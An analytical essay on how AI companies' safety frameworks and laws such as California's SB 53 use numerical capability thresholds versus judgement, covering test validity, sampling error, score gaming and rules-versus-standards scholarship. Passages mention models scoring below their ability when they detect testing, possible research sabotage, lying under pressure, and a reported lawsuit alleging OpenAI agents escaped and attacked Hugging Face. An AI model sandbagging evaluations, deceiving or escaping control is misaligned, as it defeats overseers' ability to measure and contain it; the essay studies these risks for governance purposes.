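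If a company uses a number at all, it usually applies it to the test result. Someone still has to decide how much help is "meaningful" enough to be dangerous and when safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk.

### Policies that give numbers

Among the twelve companies, METR singles out xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, for their heavy emphasis on numbers.

A February 2025 draft by xAI (2025) left the maximum score on the virology test blank and suggested 15% as an example. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. In August, xAI (2025) replaced this limit with two others. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry and have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK.

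Unlike the draft cutoff, which was based on how well the model answered questions about laboratory work, the August limit is based on how often it answers restricted questions. A model that could answer those questions better than any virologist can meet the limit by refusing. Refusals may be enough for a public chatbot, but they offer little protection if someone steals the model and removes its safeguards.

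On 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) repeated both numerical limits in a framework that it said complied with the law. It also replaced its own figure for a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths, with California's definition, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. xAI (2026) dropped both limits in its June 2026 framework. Under that framework, it compares each risk with a set of tiers, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

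California might have been able to enforce the two limits under SB 53 while they were in effect. Dropping them reduced xAI's risk of violating its own rules. It may also have been a sensible response to the limits' weaknesses, and the change alone does not show why xAI made it.

A score just below a limit would be equally ambiguous. Suppose an xAI model had scored 0.49 on MASK in 2025, when the company's limit was 0.5. The company might have adjusted the model until it passed, or trained it for other purposes and happened to get that score. It might also have chosen the limit after seeing how its existing models performed, much as American officials seem to have set their 2026 chip limit around chips already on sale. Distinguishing these explanations would require records of earlier tests and of what the company changed between them.

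The AI developer Magic's 2024 policy requires it to put full tests for dangerous capabilities in place if a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Magic must do this before it releases the model or develops it much further. The threshold doesn't have to be exact, because crossing it only leads to more testing. But the policy covers biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and a coding score is a weak indicator that a model is unusually good at biology.

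Anthropic's own rules once required it to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as operations, had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than well. It has since dropped the fourfold interval too. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

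Anthropic had trouble meeting its early numeric requirements. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish a required safety margin, meant to allow for a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company said that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. The three-day delay probably endangered nobody, but outsiders could recognise it as a breach. They would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had misjudged whether a model was "significantly" more capable.

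### Thresholds that rely on judgement

Most companies describe their thresholds in words. Microsoft, in a policy quoted by METR, says it does so because the science is young and qualitative thresholds can be adapted to different models. A model reaches the first weapons threshold in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework when its help to people with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's framework once had a medium risk level, which o1-preview reached. Version 2 keeps only the High and Critical levels, and Critical requires safeguards even during development.

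Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. The company worries that such systems could make every other danger arrive sooner.

| Date | What Anthropic changed or decided |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it into two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
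| February 2026 | Adopted a new test: whether AI could compress two years of progress into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified that "progress" means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing |
| November 2026 | Decided that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build |

The numbers in the current version don't come from a test. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects the rate of progress to double, plausibly because of AI, and the doubling seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

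Doubling has a particular meaning here. Suppose that, in a normal year, developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

The July change matters if progress would otherwise slow down. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly improvement from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold improvement add up to a ninefold improvement. The threshold is still not met, because Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as it was in the fastest extended period the company saw before AI contributed much. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of that.

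The change made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic later said that it had met the threshold anyway, which suggests that the company was not trying to avoid it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published a document judging, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

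No test score could have supported that decision, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Relying on judgement let Anthropic act early, but it also means that outsiders have to trust the company's forecast, as they would have had to if it had decided the other way.

The consequences of crossing the threshold are also less automatic than they used to be. Under the current policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model that crosses it and has significant redactions. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models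 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic do this at any time, so the pause is not evidence that crossing the threshold required it.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. First, preset capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. It added safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. Second, it said that no company could meet the most demanding safeguards alone, and that one that paused might fall behind less careful rivals. It therefore separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

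The obvious objection is that this rewards a company for finding its own promises difficult. Anthropic's ambiguous results could equally have justified a stricter rule that treats a threshold as crossed unless the company can show otherwise. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, agrees with part of the diagnosis, arguing that capability evaluations are not on track for the role that if-then commitments give them. That is a reason to distrust both a precise cutoff and a company's assurance that a model is safely below a vague one.

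European regulators have pushed in the opposite direction from the companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, asks signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company can comply without choosing a test score, but it must explain in advance what would count as reaching the next tier.

### Whether a test measures the danger

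A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a test lacks construct validity, a company can calculate the score correctly and still learn little about the danger.

In 2025, xAI used a test called MASK to help judge the risk of losing control of a model. MASK asks a model something neutrally, then pressures it to lie, and compares the two answers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the test nearly irrelevant to this risk. That may be slightly too strong, since a model that readily lies to users is harder to oversee. But a model could answer nearly every MASK question honestly, meeting even a lower cutoff for dishonest answers, and still sabotage a company's research when it had the chance.

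The result may also depend on instructions that the model does not always receive. xAI said that it used a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that comes before the conversation, to tell its models not to deceive users. A business that buys access to a model may be able to write its own system prompt. A passing score obtained with xAI's prompt would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves with the business's prompt.

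The biology section of WMDP, another test that xAI used, measures dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A high score could exaggerate the danger, because someone trying to make a pathogen also has to obtain materials, carry out experiments and notice when they have gone wrong. A low score could understate the danger if the model is bad at multiple-choice questions but good at guiding a person through a procedure step by step.

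A policy can also fail to cover a danger because it sets no numerical threshold for it. In December 2025, xAI reported that its models were worse than human professionals at cyberattacks, and it relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse. By June 2026, xAI was warning that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help in planning operations and exploiting software. The December framework had no numerical limit for cyberattacks, so a model could have become much more dangerous in that area without changing either of the two scores that determined whether xAI could release it.

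### How scores change when ability doesn't

Developers can raise or lower a score without changing what a model can do. They usually want high scores, because those attract customers. A threshold for dangerous abilities gives them a reason to want low scores, which can be easier to get.

A developer can keep a model's score below a threshold by putting little effort into the test, for example by not having the model reason step by step or not taking the best of several answers. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests in the first year of its policy lacked one of these basic techniques, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Its first policy set the compute for drawing out a model's abilities at 1%. The 2024 version instead told testers to match the effort they would expect from a potential attacker. That is closer to the real concern, but two honest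 testers could disagree about how hard an attacker would try. A model may also score below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and the cutoff is 50%. With one attempt per problem, it scores about 20%. If it gets ten attempts and one success is enough, its expected score is:

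1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model always fails the same problems, extra attempts won't help.

A stricter scoring rule has the opposite effect. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly on any one try, and the cutoff is 90%. With one try per question, it scores about 97%. If it has to answer each question correctly five times in a row, and the tries are again independent, its expected score falls below the cutoff:

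0.97^5 ≈ 86%

How a test should score repeated attempts depends on what it measures. An attacker trying to break into a computer system can keep trying, so a test of dangerous ability should usually give the model many attempts and count a single success as enough. A safeguard has to work every time, so the test should measure how often it withstands repeated attempts. Under xAI's limit of 1 in 20, a model that answered 4% of restricted requests would pass. If attempts were independent, a user who asked 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer.

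Developers can also choose between versions of a test. LiveCodeBench, for example, adds new problems over time, and a model may do better on old ones because it saw them in training. This leakage, known as contamination, raises a score without a matching rise in general ability. A cutoff of 50% is therefore ambiguous unless the policy specifies which problems count. Training on questions that resemble those in a test for dangerous capabilities might also push a model's score over the cutoff when its general ability doesn't warrant it.

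A developer that wanted a low score could do the reverse and train a model to forget the relevant facts. WMDP was built partly to measure methods for doing this, which are called unlearning. The score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is really gone. If it is, the model is safer and the lower score is deserved. If a little further training brings the knowledge back, the developer has improved the score far more than the model's safety.

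Selective reporting requires no change to any model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that can do this may publish only the best result, even if that result is partly luck.

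They also found that some companies had much more Arena data to learn from. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received about 30%. They estimated that even a limited amount of extra data could improve performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms.

The study shows that developers test many versions of a model when a ranking matters to them. These companies were competing for high scores, so it is not evidence that anyone has hidden a dangerous ability. But a company could use the same method to get a low score, by running a danger test on 27 versions and reporting the lowest. The company would be ignoring the purpose of its own policy, but an outsider who saw only the published score could not tell.

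### Sampling error near a cutoff

Even a careful and honest tester can get the wrong side of a line by chance. Suppose a company must add safeguards to any model that can solve more than 50% of a certain kind of problem. It gives a model 100 such problems, and the model solves 52. The standard error of that score is:

√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

The standard error is five percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate runs from about 42% to 62%. The model's score has crossed the company's 50% threshold, but the company has little evidence that the true rate is above 50%.

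Mistakes are common in both directions. A model with a true rate of 48% would score above 50% on such a test about 31% of the time, and its developer would add safeguards that the policy didn't call for. A model with a true rate of 52% would score 50% or less about 38% of the time, and its developer would omit safeguards that the policy required.

Making a test longer reduces its margin of error, but slowly. To measure a rate near 50% to within two percentage points, a company would need about 2,400 problems. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are much shorter because experts have to write and check each task. Cybench, a test of hacking skills, has 40 tasks, so solving one more raises the score by 2.5 points, and the margin of error around a score of 50% is about 15 points. Running the same 40 tasks again would reduce the effect of luck in the model's answers, but it would not correct for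 tasks that happened to be unusually easy or hard for that model.

Low cutoffs have the same problem. Suppose a model really answers 7% of restricted questions, above xAI's old limit of 5%. On a test with 100 questions, it would still meet the limit about 16% of the time. With 1,000 questions, its chance of passing would fall below 1%.

A company therefore has to decide how to treat a model when its test results are uncertain. If it adds safeguards only when it is confident that a model is above the line, it will release some dangerous models without them. If it adds them whenever a model might be above the line, it will restrict some harmless ones. Anthropic says it took the second approach when its results were unclear. Under that approach, a small test makes safeguards more likely because it leaves more room for doubt. Under the first approach, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards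 has a reason to keep its tests small.

### When every model passes

A test becomes saturated when models do so well that it no longer separates them. A simple formula from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, shows why:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. A model one unit more able has an expected score of 73%. But for a model already four units above the test's difficulty, another unit raises the expected score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a 100-question test, that difference would usually be too small to notice.

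Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer basic virology questions probably can't guide someone through making a virus, but a model that answers them all may or may not be able to. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.

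The company then supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had become available by the time such studies finished. A developer therefore has to choose between quick tests that provide too little information and thorough tests whose results apply to an outdated model.

A developer can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but then it has to choose a new cutoff, because a score of 60% on the new test may reflect more ability than 95% on the old one. Choosing a new cutoff lets a developer correct a poor threshold, but it also lets a less honest developer set the line just above its latest model's score.

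### A trigger based on an index

An index that combines many tests could last longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses item response theory to place models and tests on the same scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, this allows a model's ability to be estimated from only some of the tests. Epoch AI can therefore add harder tests as old ones become saturated, without restarting the scale. Anthropic has used a version of the method, with some internal tests, in evaluations for its own policy. Such an index could also help show whether progress has doubled, which a single test could not do for long.

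*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, proposes using the index as a trigger. AI companies would commit to devoting a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 points, and more after that. The share is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs.

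The choice of 205 rests on a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, at $700 billion, and the damage from the worst AI-related attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. A rise of five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI models could complete, and ptd assumes that it also doubles the danger. From 169 to 205 is 36 points, so the danger would grow by a factor of:

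2^(36 ÷ 5) ≈ 147

An attack 147 times as damaging as the Binance hack would cause about $440 billion to $880 billion in losses, a range that includes the cost figure for Chernobyl.

ptd describes the assumption about danger as heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If danger doubled every eight points, the same rise would multiply it by only about 23, for damage of roughly $70 billion to $140 billion. If it doubled every four points, the factor would be 512 and the damage would exceed $1.5 trillion. The number 205 is better understood as a point for negotiation than as an estimate of when AI becomes as dangerous as a nuclear reactor. ptd also thinks that 25% is far too little for models that strong, but hopes that a modest commitment would set a precedent for stricter ones.

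An index trigger would be harder to game than a cutoff on a single test, because a developer would have to lower its model's results on many tests. But it would be a weaker guide to any particular danger. A model could reach 205 through mathematics and programming despite having little ability in virology, and a specialised biology model could be dangerous at a much lower score. The choice of tests would also matter. Leaving out the programming tests would lower the estimated ability of a model that is much better at programming than at anything else, even though the method can handle missing results.

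The scale can also change. Two weeks before ptd's proposal, Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method (*Our latest work*, 2026). Researchers should improve their methods, but when they do, a company that has promised to act at a score of 205 could end up with more or less time before it has to act. Its commitment would have to specify a version of the index or explain how to convert scores between versions.

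The 25% share would also need a rule for what counts toward it. Companies already use compute to train models to refuse dangerous requests, to test them before release and to monitor their use. Suppose a company uses 10% of its compute for safety research and another 15% for these tasks. If the rule counted both, the company could meet the commitment without changing anything.

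## When law should use a number and when a standard

Company safety policies have been moving from test scores towards judgement, while the main laws on frontier AI still start with a number. Legal scholars have argued for decades about when each works better, but most of them were thinking of contracts, taxes or company accounts. Frontier AI has far fewer companies than those fields, and its products change every few months.

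### Kaplow's cost comparison

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the effort involved in rules and standards. Lawmakers who write a rule do most of the work in advance, by studying the problem and deciding what the law will require. A standard is easier to write, but companies then have to work out what it means for them, and courts have to interpret it when they judge past conduct.

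Suppose a standard costs 200 units to write and 25 each time someone applies it, while a rule costs 1,000 to write and 5 to apply. The rule costs 800 more at the start and saves 20 each time:

800 ÷ 20 = 40 applications

After 40 applications, the rule and the standard would each have cost 1,200 units in total. After 400, the standard would have cost 10,200 and the rule 3,000. By this reasoning, hiring law is a good candidate for a rule, since the EEOC expected up to 80,000 investigations a year when it adopted the four-fifths ratio.

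Frontier AI is a less obvious case. If ten developers each release three models a year, a rule about how to make those models safe would be applied 30 times a year and would have to last 16 months to be worth writing. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research four times between October 2024 and July 2026, and none of the versions it replaced had lasted a year. A legislature would revise a rule less often, but that would leave outdated rules in force.

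Kaplow also considers how people decide what to do before any case reaches a court. Suppose knowing the law is worth 20 units to a small developer, because it could avoid a fine or an unnecessary safeguard. If a lawyer charges 5 units to explain a rule and 40 to predict how a court would apply a standard, the developer will pay for advice about the rule but guess at the standard. A standard that produces excellent decisions in court may therefore influence behaviour less than a cruder rule that people can understand cheaply. The argument is weaker for the largest developers, which can easily afford the 40 units.

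Kaplow separates this question of timing from how simple the law should be. A rule can be complicated, and a court can apply a standard simply, for example by asking only whether a developer tested its model before release. Critics who call the 10^26 threshold crude are objecting to its simplicity. Lawmakers could respond by writing a more detailed rule instead of switching to a standard.

### Over- and under-inclusion

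In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a restaurant that bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive, because it keeps out well-behaved dogs, and under-inclusive, because it allows other sources of annoyance. Schauer argues that rules always have this problem. If the manager admitted every dog that seemed unlikely to annoy anyone, the restaurant would no longer have a rule about dogs, only a general aim of keeping customers happy.

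People who adopt a rule therefore accept some wrong results in exchange for not having to trust whoever applies it. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes that person would make without the rule. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI models are dangerous:

| Method | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered | Total mistakes | Cost if each miss is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
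| Compute cutoff covering 18 models, 7 of them dangerous | 3 | 11 | 14 | 71 |
| Regulator who is right 80% of the time | 2 | 18 | 20 | 58 |
| Regulator who is right 60% of the time | 4 | 36 | 40 | 116 |

The cutoff makes the fewest mistakes, but the better regulator does less harm if missing a dangerous model is much worse than covering a harmless one. The weaker regulator makes more mistakes than the cutoff and also does more harm. The case for judgement therefore depends heavily on having skilled regulators.

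Adding detail to a rule can reduce its errors but make it harder to apply. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver compares three ways to stop unsafe pilots from flying airliners. The law could ban pilots over 60, which anyone can understand, although many older pilots are safe and some younger ones are not. It could ban anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk", which fits the purpose but leaves pilots unsure whether the ban covers them. Or it could use tables that combine many medical measurements with experience. The tables might be precise and accurate, but they would be hard to apply.

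Pistillo and Villalobos's separate cutoffs for distilled and expanded models have the same problem as Diver's tables. They would fit the risk better than a single number but would be harder to apply, and developers would keep inventing methods that the cutoffs didn't cover.

### Discretion and equality

Lawyers also disagree about rules and standards for reasons that have little to do with cost or accuracy. Kennedy (1976) argues in *Form and substance in private law adjudication* that this dispute is part of a larger moral, economic and political conflict. People who value self-reliance tend to prefer rules, which let everyone pursue their own interests up to a known line. People who believe we owe each other more tend to prefer standards, which require us to consider how our conduct affects others. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations can ignore California's frontier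 law, but a duty of reasonable care would require it to consider how its model might harm people.

Supporters of rules and supporters of standards both say they are defending equality, as Kathleen Sullivan explains in *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), an article on the US Supreme Court. Supporters of rules argue that officials have less room to favour their friends if everyone faces the same line. Supporters of standards reply that equal treatment sometimes means taking account of differences. For example, two companies may each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but only one of the models can help plan a cyberattack. A compute cutoff treats them alike, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is fair.

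The US government's reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip show why companies might distrust rules that leave decisions to officials' discretion. Under a published cutoff, officials can still change their minds, but they have to announce the new cutoff and apply it to Nvidia's competitors too.

Discretion is both more useful and more dangerous when there are only a few developers. A regulator responsible for ten companies can learn how each one works and ask for safeguards that suit its models. It could also single out a company for political reasons, and there would be few comparable cases to show that the company had been treated differently.

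### Creative compliance

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) examines "creative compliance", McBarnet's term for obeying the words of a law in a way that defeats its purpose. The paper draws on McBarnet's research with Christopher Whelan into British tax and accounting. Creative compliance is narrower than gaming, which also includes false reporting. People who practise it can always say they did nothing illegal, and even if they lose in court, they usually escape the stigma of fraud.

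One British device of the 1980s exploited two bright lines in company law. A company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. The law defined a subsidiary as a business in which the parent owned more than half of the equity or controlled who sat on the board. To hide a risky venture, a parent could do the following:

1. Set up a new company with its bank, with each owning exactly half of the shares.
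2. Let each side appoint half of the directors.
3. Give its own directors two votes each and the bank's directors one.

The parent controlled every board decision without meeting either part of the definition, so the venture's debts stayed out of the parent's accounts. Well-known British companies routinely used such devices.

Closing one gap in a rule can also open another. When employers paid bonuses in shares to avoid a payroll tax, the government extended the tax to anything traded on a recognised exchange, so some employers switched to paying bonuses in fine wine. Similarly, Nvidia made the A800 fit the 2022 limit by reducing the one specification that mattered.

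McBarnet attributes creative compliance partly to the nature of law and partly to an attitude that treats the law as raw material. Creative compliance also takes money and expertise, which frontier developers have. Rules with exemptions and precise definitions give them the most opportunities to do this. The EU's exemption for publicly available synthetic data may be an example, because a developer could publish its synthetic training data mainly to lower its compute total.

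David Weisbach, a tax scholar, explains in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why this problem is worse in some areas than in others. Any reasonably simple rule gets unusual cases wrong. That matters little if those cases stay unusual, but taxpayers can choose how to arrange their affairs. Once they discover an arrangement that the rule treats too generously, many adopt it.

Suppose that a compute threshold works for ordinary training but badly underestimates distilled models, and that 2 of every 100 developers use distillation. The rule is wrong 2% of the time. If another 28 switch to distillation to avoid the duties above the threshold, it is wrong 30% of the time. Lawmakers can add a provision on distillation, then another for whatever developers try next, but the law gets longer each time. Weisbach proposes combining fairly simple rules with a general standard against abuse, so that lawmakers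 do not have to anticipate every scheme.

American tax law has a standard against avoidance called the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. An AI version could cover two companies that split a training run solely so that each stays below 10^26 operations. It would not cover most of the Claude models below that threshold, because efficient training has an obvious commercial purpose. The standard therefore could not correct a threshold that technical progress has made obsolete.

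Tax lawyers also dispute how well these standards work. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, objects that the traditional anti-abuse tests weigh the facts of a case without considering the statute the taxpayer allegedly abused. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which has led to inconsistency and confusion. Choi would keep the tests as presumptions that the statute's text or purpose could rebut.

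### How companies game standards

British regulators tried to stop creative accounting by replacing rules with principles, but McBarnet describes several ways companies and their advisers weakened those principles. One principle required companies to report the substance of a transaction, whatever its legal form. It took nine years and four drafts to adopt, because critics called it vague and impractical. Critics also asked for guidance on how to apply it, and some advisers treated the resulting examples as new rules to work around.

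The European Commission's indicative cutoff of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models is guidance of this kind. Developers needed the guidance, but it also gives them another threshold they can try to stay under.

Companies can also find an interpretation that suits them. In 1989 Parliament replaced the definition of a subsidiary with a broader one that depended on whether the parent "actually exercised" control, and deliberately left that phrase undefined. Some companies responded by forming joint ventures in which two owners each held half. Both owners could then claim that neither exercised control, so the venture's debts appeared in neither company's accounts.

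A frontier developer has similar room to interpret its own promises, such as Anthropic's commitment to analyse any new model that is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. A duty to take "reasonable" precautions is also weak because what is reasonable may depend on a safeguard's cost, which the developer usually knows better than the regulator and has an incentive to exaggerate.

Regulators may also be reluctant to use a standard even when they have one. Britain's accounting review panel said it would stop creative compliance by using the overriding principle that accounts must be "true and fair". According to McBarnet, it never did so in its first ten years, and it used the principle that accounts must reflect the substance of transactions only once, against a small company. If the panel had lost a case, it could have encouraged more avoidance, and critics were ready to accuse it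 of making up the law.

In 1981 the authorities successfully prosecuted directors for including in their accounts a company they had not fully acquired, but the prosecution backfired. Other companies then cited the case as proof that they had to leave out any business outside the exact definition of a subsidiary.

A more serious danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. After heavy lobbying, British tax officials negotiated with professional bodies over how far they would apply a new doctrine against tax avoidance. Those talks may have been proper, but a regulator that depends on a few AI companies for technical knowledge could easily come to share their view of what is reasonable. Companies also influence numbers, including California's revenue cutoff, but anyone can read a new figure in the bill. If officials gradually apply a standard more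 leniently, there may be no public record of the change.

The uncertainty of a standard can also help a regulator. A company that doesn't know where the line is may stay further away from it. The British reformers hoped for this effect, but it fades if the regulator never acts.

### Two disputes over OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year by not following its own safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports both sides.

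In May, OpenAI published the document that SB 53 requires, its Frontier Governance Framework. It committed the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three, and the tier would determine the safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The documents it published with these models mention none of the tiers.

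OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that policy's highest rating for cyberattacks. The company calls the older policy the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". By this account, it has done the work the newer document describes, under different headings. The Midas Project replies that the older policy contains no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI has published nothing equivalent for that risk.

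OpenAI's defence is fairly strong for cyberattacks, because a reader can see that it assessed the model and rated the danger as severe. Its defence is much weaker for loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether its framework also required it to publish them.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had promised something specific. Anyone can check whether a document contains a tier from one to three. If OpenAI had promised to "consider significant risks appropriately", outsiders would have had little to check. A law that holds companies to their own promises therefore gives them a reason to make vague ones, although SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring them to describe the thresholds they use.

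The second dispute concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. California had said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but in November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over it. The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The front page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Both are broad standards that apply to businesses of every kind, and neither mentions training compute.

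According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

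The lawsuit illustrates what Weisbach wanted standards to do, since it lets the state act on a case that its bright lines appear to have missed. It also has the drawbacks that Kaplow described. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", so both sides will have to spend heavily to establish what OpenAI should have known. Other developers must wait for the outcome to learn what the law required of them in July.

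### *From Principles to Rules*

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this debate to frontier AI. They use "principle" to mean a broad requirement such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", which is close to what lawyers call a standard. A rule might instead specify a protocol for testing models. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum. Under their framework, policymakers ask how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it.

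"From Principles to Rules", a paper on regulating frontier AI, recommends that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and independent parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. As knowledge improves, the law should probably rely more on rules, though some requirements could be rules from the start.

These recommendations rest on seven assumptions, and the authors accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if the assumptions are wrong. Events since 2024 support some more than others:

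| Assumption in 2024 | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Strong support. In December 2025 xAI rated its models below human professionals at cyberattacks, and six months later it warned that frontier models could meaningfully help attackers. |
| Many safety practices are still new | Strong support. Anthropic could not tell whether some of its models had crossed its own thresholds. |
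| Developers are best placed to improve those practices | Mixed. METR, an outside group, introduced the idea of company safety policies, and Anthropic borrowed a method from Epoch AI for its evaluations. |
| Developers' incentives conflict with the public interest | Some support. California accuses OpenAI of putting growth before safety, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for stricter laws. |
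| Regulators lack expertise and information | Support, partly from allegations. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. |
| Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules | Little evidence. New York City's regulator did poorly at judging compliance with the hiring-audit law, but it has no experience with frontier AI. |
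| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Plausible for the largest companies, much less so for small ones. |

A system based on principles has a problem when developers have reasons to cut corners and regulators can't see what they are doing, because a broad duty to be safe leaves most decisions to the developers. Schuett and colleagues address this in their second and third recommendations, so governments that adopt only the first are not following their advice.

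California came close to doing that, since SB 53 requires neither particular safeguards nor independent audits. The first prominent complaint about a developer's framework came from a nonprofit that had read published documents. The governor's November proposals for independent testing would move the state towards what Schuett and colleagues recommended.

When regulators are weak, lawmakers have reason to use numerical rules as well as to give them more staff. A small agency can check whether an incident report arrived on time much more easily than it can judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate. But nobody yet knows which numbers would make a model safe. For now, precise rules are most useful for getting regulators the information they will need whether they later write detailed rules or enforce broad principles.

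### Whom the law covers and what it requires

A law on frontier AI has to set out which developers it covers and what they must do. The arguments for using numerical thresholds are much stronger for deciding who is covered than for setting their duties.

Kaplow's arithmetic gives one reason to use a number for deciding whom a law covers and a standard for what they must do. Suppose the developer of each of Epoch AI's 201 models above 10^23 operations has to find out whether the EU's heavier duties apply. If a number saves 20 units each time, it saves 4,020 in total, well above the extra 800 it costs to write. A detailed rule about what the developers of the about eighteen models above 10^25 must do would save only 360. The unit costs are invented, and developers of obviously weak models would spend little under either approach, but many more companies have to ask whether a law covers them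 than have to carry out its duties.

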